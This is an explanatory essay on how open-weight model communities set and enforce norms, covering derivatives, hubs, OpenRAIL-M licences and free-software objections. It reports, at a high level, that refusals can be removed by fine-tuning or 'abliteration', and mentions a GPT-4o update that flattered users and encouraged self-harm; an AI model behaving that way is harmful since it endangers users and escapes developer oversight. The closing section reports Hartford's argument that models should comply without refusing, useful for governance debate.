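# How open-model communities decide and enforce norms on model values

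## Who shapes an open model after release

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) applies the term "open-weight" to AI models whose weights, the parameters that determine their output, are freely available for download. Anyone can run such a model. "Open source" requires more than published weights, and most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code to themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases, and none of the developers supplied the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the standard definition of open source, asks for.

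Developers usually train an open model to refuse certain requests, and some also publish a list of forbidden uses. Anyone who has the weights can train away the refusals or ignore the list, and then share the changed copy. The limits on an open model therefore depend on many people besides its developer, including hobbyists who retrain it, sites that host it and companies that build products on it.

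### What the developer gives up

When a company runs a model on its own servers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, users send requests but have no access to the weights. The company can monitor how people use the model, cut off an account, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against open release of the most capable models, lists these powers and points out that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy.

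A developer can undo a change to a model it hosts, but it cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from a single site. OpenAI could not reverse that release, because even if it deleted its own copy, the copies on other people's machines would still work and their owners could upload them elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that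 it cannot guarantee users will adopt it.

Some safeguards are filters that screen requests or answers. These are separate programs, so a person running the model at home can leave them off. Refusals are built into the model's weights, but a modest amount of further training can remove them. So can editing the weights directly without training, which hobbyists call "abliteration". Developers have tried to train models to resist such tampering, but according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, minutes of training on a few dozen examples were enough to undo the methods of the time.

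Knowledge that a model never learned is harder to add after release. Casper and colleagues read the research so far as suggesting that developers can build more durable limits by leaving whole fields of science or engineering out of the training data. The same approach does little for refusals or toxic language, and one group that tried a version of it on gpt-oss found it ineffective. So developers probably have the most lasting influence over a model's dangerous technical knowledge and the least over its willingness to comply with requests, which is what most people mean by a model's values.

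OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that once the models are out, determined attackers could fine-tune them, and the company could neither add protections nor revoke access. OpenAI therefore simulated such an attack before release by retraining gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. An internal advisory group concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. The exercise gave OpenAI an estimate of how dangerous a modified copy might be, but no control over what modified copies would do.

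People want open weights for the same features that cause these difficulties. A hospital can run an open model without sending records to an outside company, speakers of a neglected language can adapt one to their language, and independent researchers can study a model's internals.

### How people change a model and pass it on

Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that a user loads with a base model to change its output. For example, an adapter can make an image generator depict a particular person. The usual kind is called a LoRA. Merging blends the weights of two or more models into one. A quantised copy stores each weight less precisely, so it takes up less memory and runs on ordinary computers. OpenAI compressed most of gpt-oss's weights to about four bits each before release, and the smaller of the two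 models runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. The result of any of these methods is called a derivative model.

People share both base models and derivatives through hubs, sites that host models uploaded by others. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) studies three: Hugging Face, the software site GitHub, and Civitai, which specialises in image generation. Hugging Face is by far the most important for open weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which traced 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models, calls it the primary global platform for sharing them since 2019. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Nvidia had agreed to buy the hub, which he said had more than 3 million models and 18 million users.

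Two documents normally accompany a model on a hub: a licence and a model card. The licence sets the legal terms for using the weights. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows any use so long as people keep the copyright notices. Other licences contain use restrictions, which forbid purposes such as harassment or malware. Developers often put these restrictions in a separate acceptable use policy that the licence incorporates. The model card is the page that describes the model. In *Model Cards*, Hugging Face asks uploaders to cover the model's intended uses, limitations, training and test results. It also provides a field for the base model, so that visitors can see whether a model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy of another model. According to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, people may publish a model without a card.

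Popular models nearly always have a card but much less often have rules about use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, 425 had an explicit licence, and 106 referred to an acceptable use policy.

### From developer to user

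Who controls a model's values depends on whether "values" means its behaviour (what it will and will not do when asked) or its permitted uses (what its makers and hosts allow). OpenAI addressed both when it released gpt-oss. It trained the models to refuse requests for illicit advice and published them under the Apache 2.0 licence with a usage policy. Behaviour and permission do not always match, since a model may readily carry out a task that its licence forbids or refuse one that its licence allows.

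Suppose a company trains a text model called Heron to refuse anything that resembles hacking. It releases Heron with a licence that forbids malware and harassment, and a model card that describes the model's limits. At this point, what Heron will do roughly matches what the licence permits, and the company has chosen both.

A teacher of computer security downloads Heron and finds that it will not explain how well-known attacks work, even to students learning to stop them. Over a weekend, the teacher fine-tunes it on a few hundred worked answers and publishes the result as Heron-Classroom, which does explain the attacks. The teacher has changed the model's behaviour but cannot lift the developer's ban on malware, which still covers anyone the licence binds. The teacher also decides whether to tell people about the ban by copying the licence to the new model's card.

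Next, a redistributor compresses Heron-Classroom into several sizes for laptops. Redistributors are accounts that repackage other people's models, usually as quantised copies. In its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face encourages such copies to help people with limited computing power, and asks uploaders to link them to the base model. The redistributor need not intend to change how the model behaves, but it influences which versions of Heron people use, because those with ordinary machines will mostly run the compressed ones. It also writes a new model card, which may omit the teacher's warnings.

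The hub that hosts a model can show it normally, label it, remove it, or gate it by making users accept terms or ask permission before they download it. None of these choices changes copies that people have already downloaded.

An application builder then picks the laptop version for a paid course. The builder writes standing instructions that keep the model to the course exercises, adds a filter, and sets terms for customers. A builder can use these measures to restore limits that a fine-tuner removed, or to add ones the original developer never thought of. OpenAI expects that some companies using gpt-oss will need to add extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products.

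The student at the end of the chain can do little in the app beyond rewording a request, but can also download any version of Heron that is still available and run it privately, without a filter or monitoring.

Heron is invented, but the same pattern is easy to find among real models. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's public list, *Models*, showed 117,000 downloads for a release that month from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 1.38 million for a compressed copy from another account. Further down the page were two more copies whose names indicated that someone had removed the model's refusals. Download counts are a rough guide because automated systems also fetch files, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten to one.

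Hugging Face (2026), in a spring review that draws on work by Longpre and colleagues, reports that developers with no company or institution behind them accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Many of them specialise in compressing, adapting and reposting other people's models, and Hugging Face credits them with steering a meaningful part of what typical users can run. Alibaba's Qwen family of models had more than 113,000 derivatives in March 2026. By the end of November it had more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's autumn figures. The same article reports that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories (project pages that hold models, datasets and applications) in September.

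### The three steps of a norm

A norm has an effect only if someone sets the rule, someone detects breaches, and someone penalizes whoever commits them. One company does all three on a hosted service, but with open weights the tasks are split among different people, and some may not be done at all.

Developers of open models can write rules more easily than they can enforce them. Heron's developer can forbid harassment in one line of a licence, but if a user runs Heron on a laptop to write abusive messages, the developer will most likely never know. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers can instead look for similar abuse on their own hosted systems, inspect publicly posted derivatives, or add watermarks and fingerprints that help trace a model to its source. These marks are harder to maintain once outsiders have the weights, and none of these methods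 fully solves the problem. Chae and colleagues similarly conclude that even where a court might uphold an acceptable use policy, the developer often has no practical way to detect violations.

Hubs and application builders each see some of what the developer misses. A hub can inspect everything on its own pages and can remove a model or close an account, but it can't see what happens on private machines. A builder sees the traffic through its own product and can cut off a customer, but that customer can still get the model from the hub. Casper and colleagues observe that open models often go through many stages of modification, frequently in different countries, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a harm.

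Complaints and penalties can come before a written rule. In 2022 the Swiss researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J, on more than 130 million posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post more than 30,000 messages on the board before shutting it off, and he put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download. In Gorwa and Veale's account, users then complained on the model's discussion page, and one reported that an innocuous sentence about climate change had produced an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let casual visitors try it. Staff later blocked access completely. Hugging Face had no content policy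 that covered the case, so the written rule had to come afterward.

### Four views of who should decide

One anonymous user objected to the block, arguing that "a model is a tool". The remark fits the view that each user should decide what a model does and take responsibility for the result. Hugging Face's staff acted on a different view, that hosts should set limits because they can see what people upload and can stop distributing it. People who write use restrictions into licences want the developer to name the forbidden uses and everyone who shares a copy of the weights to pass on the terms. Others think uploaders should first have to state where a model came from, how it behaves and what they changed, and that bans should wait until people have that information.

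Few people hold only one of these views. Chae and colleagues want to combine fuller model cards, standard use policies, and licences designed for open weights. Delangue's first offer to Kilcher also combined approaches, with more warnings on the page and fewer conveniences for casual visitors, but with the weights still available to anyone who wanted them.

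## The case for attaching use restrictions to model weights

Supporters of use restrictions want developers who worry about misuse to have an option between keeping a model private and publishing it under a permissive licence, accepting whatever people do with it. Anyone could download the weights, but they would have to avoid certain uses and pass the same conditions on with any copy they shared. The developer wouldn't have to approve each user or project.

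Since 2019, a volunteer group called the RAIL Initiative has promoted responsible AI licences (RAILs), which restrict how a work may be used. Its home page, *Responsible AI Licenses*, describes a moral dilemma for developers, who want to share their work but lose control over it when they do. The group's first licences covered source code and finished software. Its *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a licence that forbids certain uses and requires anyone who redistributes the work, or a derivative of it, to forbid at least the same ones. "Open" means that the work is free of charge and that people may release their own versions under any terms that keep those restrictions.

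### Why a licence

Members of the group set out the full argument in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020), which they presented in 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They first argue that AI methods have become so general that a developer can no longer limit harm by building for one purpose. Similar model designs can recognise a face, find cancer in a mammogram or pick out people from an unmanned vehicle. The developer may also know of weaknesses that a stranger would miss, such as gaps in the training data or a lack of testing for bias.

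The paper argues that the other remedies are inadequate. Companies and institutes have published dozens of sets of ethical guidelines, but nobody outside those organisations enforces them. Legislators can enforce rules, but they move slowly and often know little about the technology. Withholding a model prevents misuse but leaves outside researchers with less to study. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, at first releasing only a much smaller version. A licence relies on existing law. Software companies routinely limit a product to internal use or to particular countries, and Contractor and colleagues see no reason why an AI developer should not limit a model to particular kinds of behaviour.

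Under the proposal, each developer would write restrictions that reflect their own view of how people should use the system. This is the most attractive part of the proposal and also the most open to challenge. A developer can act at once and tailor the rules to a model's known faults, but no one has given developers authority over other people's conduct, and two developers may set different limits. The paper also acknowledges that the owner has to enforce the restrictions, which means detecting violations and being ready to go to court.

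Some supporters think licences can work even if lawsuits are rare. In *Stronger Together* (2023), Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, who all worked at Hugging Face, compare these licences with the open-source licences that programmers have used for decades. Most programmers know what the GPL or MIT licence requires without studying the legal text, and most respect it. Pistilli and colleagues hope that use restrictions will become a similar custom as they pass from one model to the next. That would require many models to carry the restrictions, preferably in familiar wording.

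McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, interviewed four developers who had released well-known projects under licences with such clauses. The developers said they wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it. A roboticist wanted a licence that prohibited the destruction of people and property, which ordinary open-source licences do not. Another developer said that licensing was "not our expertise" and that the team lacked the resources to write a licence itself. The interviews help explain why these four chose the licences, but they do not show whether the licences changed anyone's behaviour.

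### How BigScience chose its list

The first large test of use restrictions on model weights came from BigScience, a research collaboration that ran from May 2021 to July 2022 and trained BLOOM, a multilingual language model, on a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, with the largest group from the United States, though some registrants did little work. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) maps 308 participants with at least one traceable contribution.

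The project split into 30 working groups and tried to decide by consensus, addressing the concerns of people who were directly affected or had relevant expertise before moving on. One group drafted an ethical charter through fortnightly calls and written comments. Akiki and colleagues say that involving the wider membership took significant effort, and that the organisers used a questionnaire to adopt the final text. The questionnaire reached people who didn't have time for ethical debates but left less room to argue over individual points.

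A charter does not bind people who download the model, so BigScience also needed a licence. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, report that the organisers first considered banning commercial use. The organisers dropped the idea because they could not clearly define commercial use, and because whether someone makes money from a model is often a weaker indicator of the risk of harm than other features of the use. They instead listed forbidden uses, drawing on the uses ruled out in BLOOM's model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the European Union's draft AI Act.

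BigScience was sometimes stricter than its sources. The draft Act treated many uses of AI in policing, asylum and the courts as high-risk, so companies could sell such systems if they met a long list of requirements. BigScience's licence forbids generating information for use in any of these fields. A volunteer project had no inspectors to check whether a police force met safety requirements, so a flat ban was easier to write. The ban also rules out uses that many people would welcome, such as helping an asylum seeker's lawyer summarise a file.

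BigScience invited comments on its licence in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that the user yjernite opened on Hugging Face. One researcher, posting as murawaki, read the finished licence and objected to its requirement that users disclose when a text is machine-generated. The researcher worked on hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text, which might one day help people get around censorship, and a disclosure would defeat that purpose. A BigScience member thanked murawaki and promised to raise the matter with the others.

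RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* partly addresses such cases by letting anyone who thinks a forbidden use is harmless ask the licensor for an exception. That might suit a hospital or a university, but it helps a dissident who needs secrecy less. It also brings back some of the individual approvals that the licence was meant to avoid.

### Inside an OpenRAIL-M licence

BLOOM had its own licence, and users kept asking whether it allowed them to share the model. It did, but the name "RAIL" did not make this clear, partly because other developers had used similar terms for research-only releases. The organisers therefore wrote a version for any model and called it OpenRAIL-M, with the M standing for "model". The text is dated 18 August 2022 (BigScience, 2022).

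The grant comes first and closely resembles Apache 2.0. Users receive a worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, change, sublicense and distribute the model. They also receive a licence to any of the contributors' patents that the model would otherwise infringe. Anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses the patent licence. The licensor claims no rights in the model's output but holds users accountable for it.

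The license grant is subject to Attachment A, which lists thirteen forbidden uses. Many depend on the user's purpose or on harm to someone else, such as exploiting minors, spreading verifiably false information in order to harm people, harassing others and impersonating someone without consent. Another covers any use that breaks an applicable law, which gives the licensor a claim against conduct that is already illegal.

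Other restrictions cover uses that the drafters thought the technology could not handle safely. The licence forbids providing medical advice or interpreting medical results, however good the user's intentions. It also forbids fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights. Such rules can become outdated, because a later developer may fix the weakness that justified them. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* tells such a developer to ask the original licensor for separate permission, so the ban remains until the licensor agrees to lift it.

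The flow-down clause is meant to keep the list attached to the model as it moves. Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented text model, had released it under this licence. The teacher who made Heron-Classroom would have to:

- include the forbidden uses as an enforceable term in any licence for the new version, and tell users about them;
- give recipients a copy of the original licence;
- mark the changed files and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices.

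The teacher could otherwise choose new terms and even charge for the model. The redistributor who compressed Heron-Classroom would have the same duties. So would the application builder, because offering a model as an online service counts as distribution under the licence. The builder would have to write the restrictions into the student's terms of use.

The licence also counts a model as a derivative if someone trains it on Heron's answers to perform similarly, even though it contains none of Heron's weights. The drafters wanted to stop people from using this method, called distillation, to escape the restrictions. A hub can often tell that one model is a compressed copy of another, but it is much less likely to notice that a model was trained on another model's output.

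In paragraph 7, the licensor reserves the right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The right to restrict use is the only sanction for misuse that the licence itself spells out. It gives the licensor real power over a model it hosts, but has little practical effect on downloaded weights.

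The RAIL Initiative's FAQ suggests that a licensor first write to the offender, in case the breach was a misunderstanding, then ask the hub to take the model down, and go to court only as an exception. The group also argues that the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody actively enforces them. It is uncertain who could sue. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) asks whether the victim, BigScience or the company that modified the model could act against someone who used the modified version for harassment.

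### Later projects rewrite the terms

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, brought these licences to a much larger audience. Its licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), is dated 22 August 2022, four days after BigScience's general version. Stability AI (2023), the company behind the release, called Stable Diffusion's licence an "ethical use license" in a document for the US House of Representatives.

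According to the RAIL Initiative's FAQ, Stability AI and the research group CompVis changed BigScience's text mainly by rewriting the preamble and dropping two of the thirteen forbidden uses. They removed the disclosure rule that murawaki later objected to and the ban on impersonating people without their consent, for which BigScience had given deepfakes as the example. An image generator can produce fake pictures of real people far more readily than a language model can. The bans on harassment and harmful false information remained, so a deepfake made to humiliate someone would still break the licence, but one made for amusement might not.

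This shows the limits of BigScience's deliberation. A large group spent months discussing what its model should be used for, but produced a template that any other licensor could edit. The flow-down clause binds people who build on BLOOM, but not the developer of a separate model who copies the licence and removes a restriction.

Some users also objected to Paragraph 7, fearing that it obliged them to install every update, even one that made the model worse. BigScience had meant it for emergencies in which a newly discovered failure could cause serious harm. Yannic Kilcher, who had made GPT-4chan earlier that year, proposed a version of the license called OpenRAIL++-M that removed the duty to update and left the list of forbidden uses blank for each licensor to fill in.

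BigCode made the most systematic attempt to improve on the BigScience text. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow led the project, which aimed to build open models that write code. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports 675 participants in May 2023. Members of its research community came from 62 countries, with the most from the United States (222) and India (60). Applicants needed a professional research background and time to contribute. Working groups made most decisions, and a steering committee led by one person from each company broke ties as a last resort.

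BigCode's participants could argue about the terms of the licence, but its general type was settled early. When BigCode released its main model, StarCoder, in May 2023, it noted that it had already announced an OpenRAIL licence in its membership form. Anyone who opposed all use restrictions therefore had reason not to join.

The main dispute was with companies that might want to use the model. OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023) describes how corporate lawyers found the restrictions hard to interpret and to match with wording in their existing contracts. Some firms would have had to rewrite contracts to pass on BigScience's list of restrictions. A BigCode task force tested clauses against real commercial contracts and then let companies express the restrictions in their own format.

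BigCode also adapted the list to code, for example by forbidding the generation of malware, and added a duty to pass on documentation. Anyone who shares the model must keep its model card, and anyone who shares a modified version must supply a card of similar or better quality. This was a sensible addition, since people can only follow rules they know about. However, Hughes and colleagues say that redistributors may include "the same set of use restrictions or a similar one", and each rewording could move the terms further from the original.

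### Policies that companies write alone

Meta and Google also attach use restrictions to open-weight models, but they do not put the wording to an outside group. The harassment rules that McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, quote from three developers show how much the wording can differ on the same subject:

| Developer | What the rule forbids |
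|---|---|
| BigScience | Defaming, disparaging or otherwise harassing others |
| Meta (Llama) | Engaging in, promoting, inciting or facilitating harassment, abuse, threats or bullying |
| Google (Gemma) | Generating content that may harm people or promote harm to them, such as content that encourages hatred or helps someone to bully |

If a columnist uses a model to write a cruel but truthful satire of a politician, BigScience's word "disparage" seems to cover it, while Meta's rule probably does not unless the piece amounts to abuse. If a forum moderator generates sample insults to train a filter, BigScience's rule allows it because the moderator harasses nobody, but Google's might not, because it concerns the content itself. BigScience's rule is the shortest of the three and, read literally, forbids a negative restaurant review, so group deliberation did not produce the most precise wording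 here.

Companies can also add terms that have little to do with preventing harm. Llama 2's licence required additional permission for use by more than 700 million monthly users, which affects only the largest technology companies. OpenRAIL licences exclude such conditions by definition. McDuff and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that these licences allow unlimited use and modification apart from the restrictions on behaviour.

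A licence depends on someone being willing to enforce it, which gives company control one advantage. Meta and Google have legal departments and are likely to be around for years, whereas BigScience was already winding down in its original form when it released BLOOM. A community may write rules that more people consider legitimate but have nobody left to enforce them.

### How many models carry restrictions

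Use restrictions spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 repositories with RAIL licences on Hugging Face in September 2022, about 1% of those that had a licence. By January 2023 there were 4,035, or 10%, and a year later there were 41,700, or 24.0%. Only Apache 2.0 was more common. However, RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads, so many of the most popular models did not use them.

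Those 41,700 repositories reflect fewer than 41,700 separate decisions to restrict a model, because the flow-down clause obliges anyone who publishes a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion to keep its restrictions. Stable Diffusion made image generation the most common category, and McDuff and colleagues attribute the growth to a few prominent projects and their derivatives. The clause evidently helped pass the restrictions on to derivatives, but the repository count is little evidence of how many uploaders wanted the rules or had read them.

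Later counts used different samples and definitions:

| Date | Sample from Hugging Face | With use restrictions | Permissive or open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (McDuff and colleagues) | 174,163 repositories with a licence | 24.0%, excluding Llama 2 | 55.6% for Apache and MIT |
| May 2025 (McDuff and colleagues) | Almost 650,000 models with a licence | 12.1% | 61.5% |
| January 2026 (Chae and colleagues) | The 500 most-downloaded models, with or without a licence | 17.8% in custom licences, plus 3.4% for Gemma | 61.4% |

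Developers kept adopting the licences even as the restricted share fell from 24.0% to 12.1%. Critical Science Reading Group's *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025) lists 77,022 models under OpenRAIL licences in June 2025, nearly twice the number of RAIL repositories in January 2024. The share fell because the number of licensed models of all kinds grew faster, almost fourfold between the two McDuff counts. The reading group's figure also suggests that the 12.1% is a share of licensed models only, since 77,022 is about 4% of the 1.8 million models on the hub at the time.

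The rise to 21.2% in January 2026 is no better evidence of a trend. The earlier counts gave an obscure hobby project the same weight as Llama, while Chae and colleagues looked only at popular models, where large companies dominate. The definitions also changed. In 2024 McDuff and colleagues counted Llama 2's 3,566 repositories separately from the RAIL family, but in 2025 they treated any licence with behavioural restrictions as a RAIL. Chae and colleagues included company policies and kept unlicensed models in the total. Without the unlicensed models, the restricted share would have been 25%.

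All the counts show that permissive licences are well ahead, so a user who downloads a popular model today is more likely to get Apache 2.0 than a list of forbidden uses. Some of the people who did the counting in 2024 and 2025 helped to found or run the RAIL Initiative, and even their figures show that use restrictions are a minority practice. This is discouraging for Pistilli and colleagues' hope of a shared custom.

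Developers of the major model families differ on whether to restrict use. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma carried restrictions in the January 2026 sample, and DeepSeek had attached them to its V2 and V3 models. DeepSeek released its distilled models under the MIT licence, together with the terms of whichever base model each one used. The licences for Mistral, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi contain no behavioural restrictions.

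Alibaba and OpenAI have tried to restrict how their models are used while releasing them under a permissive licence. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the January 2026 sample, nearly all of them under Apache 2.0. In 2025 the company also published a usage policy listing restrictions, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the models' cards or licences. OpenAI's gpt-oss similarly combines Apache 2.0 with a usage policy.

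This arrangement lets a developer state its values without deterring corporate lawyers, but it leaves out the flow-down clause. Someone who repackages gpt-oss can comply with Apache 2.0 by passing on the licence and the required notices, without mentioning OpenAI's policy.

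## The case for letting each user decide what a model refuses

Some people think developers should not attach use restrictions to a model, however carefully a community drafts them. Free-software campaigners hold that a licence must let people run a program for any purpose, and that the law should deal with anyone who uses it to do harm. Many hobbyists who fine-tune models worry less about licences than about refusals, which they see as one company's morals imposed on everyone who uses its model.

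A model can satisfy one group and not the other. If the developer had released Heron, the invented text model, under Apache 2.0, anyone could have used it for any purpose, but it would still have refused the security teacher's questions. The teacher's retrained version answers them, though the developer's ban on malware still applies.

### The freedom to run a program for any purpose

Richard Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985 to support GNU, a project to build an operating system that its users could control. The foundation calls a program free if people may run it, study and change it, pass on copies, and pass on changed versions. The first of these freedoms, called Freedom 0, lets people run the program however they like, for any purpose, as Stallman explains in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. This freedom limits what a licence may forbid, but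 users must still obey the law, including laws against fraud.

Stallman argues that many use restrictions are either unnecessary or useless. A ban on fraud adds nothing in a country where fraud is already a crime. A ban on torture is useless because developers enforce licences through the state, and a state that tortures people will ignore the licence and find a legal excuse. Stallman also doubts that courts would enforce restrictions on legal activities that some people condemn, because free software licences rest on copyright, and he thinks it dangerous to stretch copyright that far.

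Stallman would oppose such terms even if courts enforced them, because people disagree about ethics. The animal-rights group PETA once proposed a licence that would forbid using software to cause pain to animals with a backbone, but Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. He is also not a pacifist, so he would reject a ban on military use.

This argument works better against some of BigScience's restrictions than others. The ban on generating information for use in policing, asylum and the courts is the kind of contested judgement that Stallman has in mind. The ban on harassment is harder for him to dismiss. Much harassment falls short of a crime and hardly anyone defends it, so he would have to rely mainly on his doubts about enforcement.

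Restrictions also accumulate. An operating system contains hundreds of components, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, people would have to check every list before starting a task. Stallman imagines one program licensed only for rap music and another licensed for any vegetable except spinach. He expects most users would give up and buy proprietary systems.

AI models have not reached that point, since an application may need only one. But merging models raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because anyone who merges two has to comply with both licences, and Meta, Google and BigScience define harassment differently. Corporate lawyers struggled to fit even BigCode's single list of restrictions into their contracts.

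Stallman objects on moral grounds that developers should not have this power over users. He argues that it would be intolerable for a pen-maker to sell pens with conditions on what people could write, even though someone may use a pen to order the torture of a dissident. He thinks developers can legitimately influence use only by deciding what features to build. By that reasoning, Heron's developer may train it to refuse questions about hacking, so long as other people are free to retrain it.

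In April 2026 the foundation's licensing manager applied these ideas to responsible AI licences. *RAIL* (wxie, 2026) reproduces the post's conclusion that any licence denying users their freedom is by definition "nonfree and unethical". Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* has longer extracts, which also complain that these licences do not require developers to supply the complete training data, the training settings or the source code, so a company can forbid harmful uses while keeping most of its own power over users. The foundation would rather see governments and communities support free tools, and developers adopt strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a program to pass on the same freedoms.

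Several Slashdot readers thought this inconsistent, since copyleft licences have long lists of conditions too. The foundation's defenders can reply that copyleft governs how people pass software on, whereas a RAIL also governs what they do with it. That difference is real, but the flow-down clause in an OpenRAIL licence works much like copyleft, and both use copyright to spread a value the licensor cares about. Another reader raised a more serious objection, that a government with vast stores of personal data could use AI for surveillance or assassination, and nobody could undo the damage. Stallman would presumably answer, as he does about torture, that such a government is the user least likely to obey a licence.

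The lawyer Kyle Mitchell was more sympathetic to the new licences. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023) took their spread as a sign that developers at the cutting edge believed use rules could do some good. He also compared them to the foundation's main licence, the GPL, which began as separate licences for particular programs before becoming a general form. But he asked whether AI developers wanted to fight abuse "or just not feel bad about enabling it". If Stallman is right about enforcement, a use restriction may do little more than ease the developer's conscience.

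### What counts as open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has long taken a similar position on software. Its definition of open source rules out licences that discriminate against a field of work, such as business or genetic research. For AI, the OSI also had to decide what a developer must publish besides a model's weights, because a person who has only the weights sees numbers rather than source code they can study and change.

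The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a public drafting process. Groups of volunteers examined existing systems, including BLOOM and Llama 2, and voted on which components people need in order to use, study, change and share them. The definition requires that people be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must release the weights, the code, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system, but may keep back data that it cannot legally share.

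BLOOM does not meet the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open-source AI because its licence restricts use. The OSI said that BLOOM and BigCode's StarCoder2 would probably pass if their makers changed the legal terms. Those terms came out of long community consultations, but the definition makes no exception for restrictions written that way. Meta, whose Llama licence also restricts use, rejected the definition.

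Free-software campaigners agreed with the OSI about use but had the opposite complaint about data, that it had asked for too little. In November the Free Software Foundation's monthly newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), carried an item on the definition, abbreviated OSAID, headed "OSAID erodes the meaning of 'open source'". The foundation's own position, as FOSS Force quotes it, is that a machine learning application is free only if all its training data and the scripts that process it respect the four freedoms. The foundation accepts that some developers may have good moral reasons for withholding data, but it would still call their applications nonfree.

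A post on the OSI's forum, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, welcomed the stricter position. Its writer argued that for many models, most of the work goes into collecting and selecting data, so outsiders who cannot see the data have no natural way to contribute. Kooyman and Siewicz presented the foundation's draft in 2025 in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*. They called it a work in progress and said that they were not machine learning experts.

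The dispute over data affects how much control users have over refusals. With the full training data, a user can look for the examples that taught a model to refuse and train a new version without them. A user who has only the weights must alter the finished model, which may damage it in other ways. Hobbyists have still altered thousands of models without the data, including many of Meta's, whose licence neither the OSI nor the foundation accepts as free.

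### Refusals as one company's morals

The best-known defence of this practice is *Uncensored Models*, a 2023 essay by Eric Hartford, who fine-tunes and publishes models. Many open chat models of the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers, so they picked up its refusals as well. Hartford judged that these models broadly followed American popular culture and American law, with a liberal and progressive bias. He thought this suited public chatbots, which in his view should not explain how to make bombs or cook methamphetamine, but he argued that people who want a different kind of model should be able to have one.

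Hartford pointed out that American popular culture is not the only culture. He argued that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserve their own model, and that even if one set of values were correct, there is no reason it should be OpenAI's. He also complained that refusals interfere with lawful uses, such as writing a convincing murderer for a novel or asking how a bomb works out of curiosity, with no plan to build one.

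Hartford said bluntly that because he owns his computer, a model running on it should answer his questions without arguing, just as his toaster makes toast when he wants it to. He also wanted what he called "composable alignment", in which each group adds its own values to a model that starts without refusals.

The argument about culture and the one about ownership lead to different results. Removing refusals produces a model that does what anyone asks, and a group that wanted a Muslim or Republican model would still have to train its own values into it. Hartford also aimed to remove biased answers, and one reader asked how he could recognise them without substituting his own bias. Someone who changes a model for other users also chooses values for them, although those users can look for another version.

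The ownership argument is convincing for a model that one person alters and runs at home, but less so once that person publishes the altered model, because strangers can then use it on people who never agreed to it. Hartford answers that each user is responsible for what they do with a model, as with a knife or a car.

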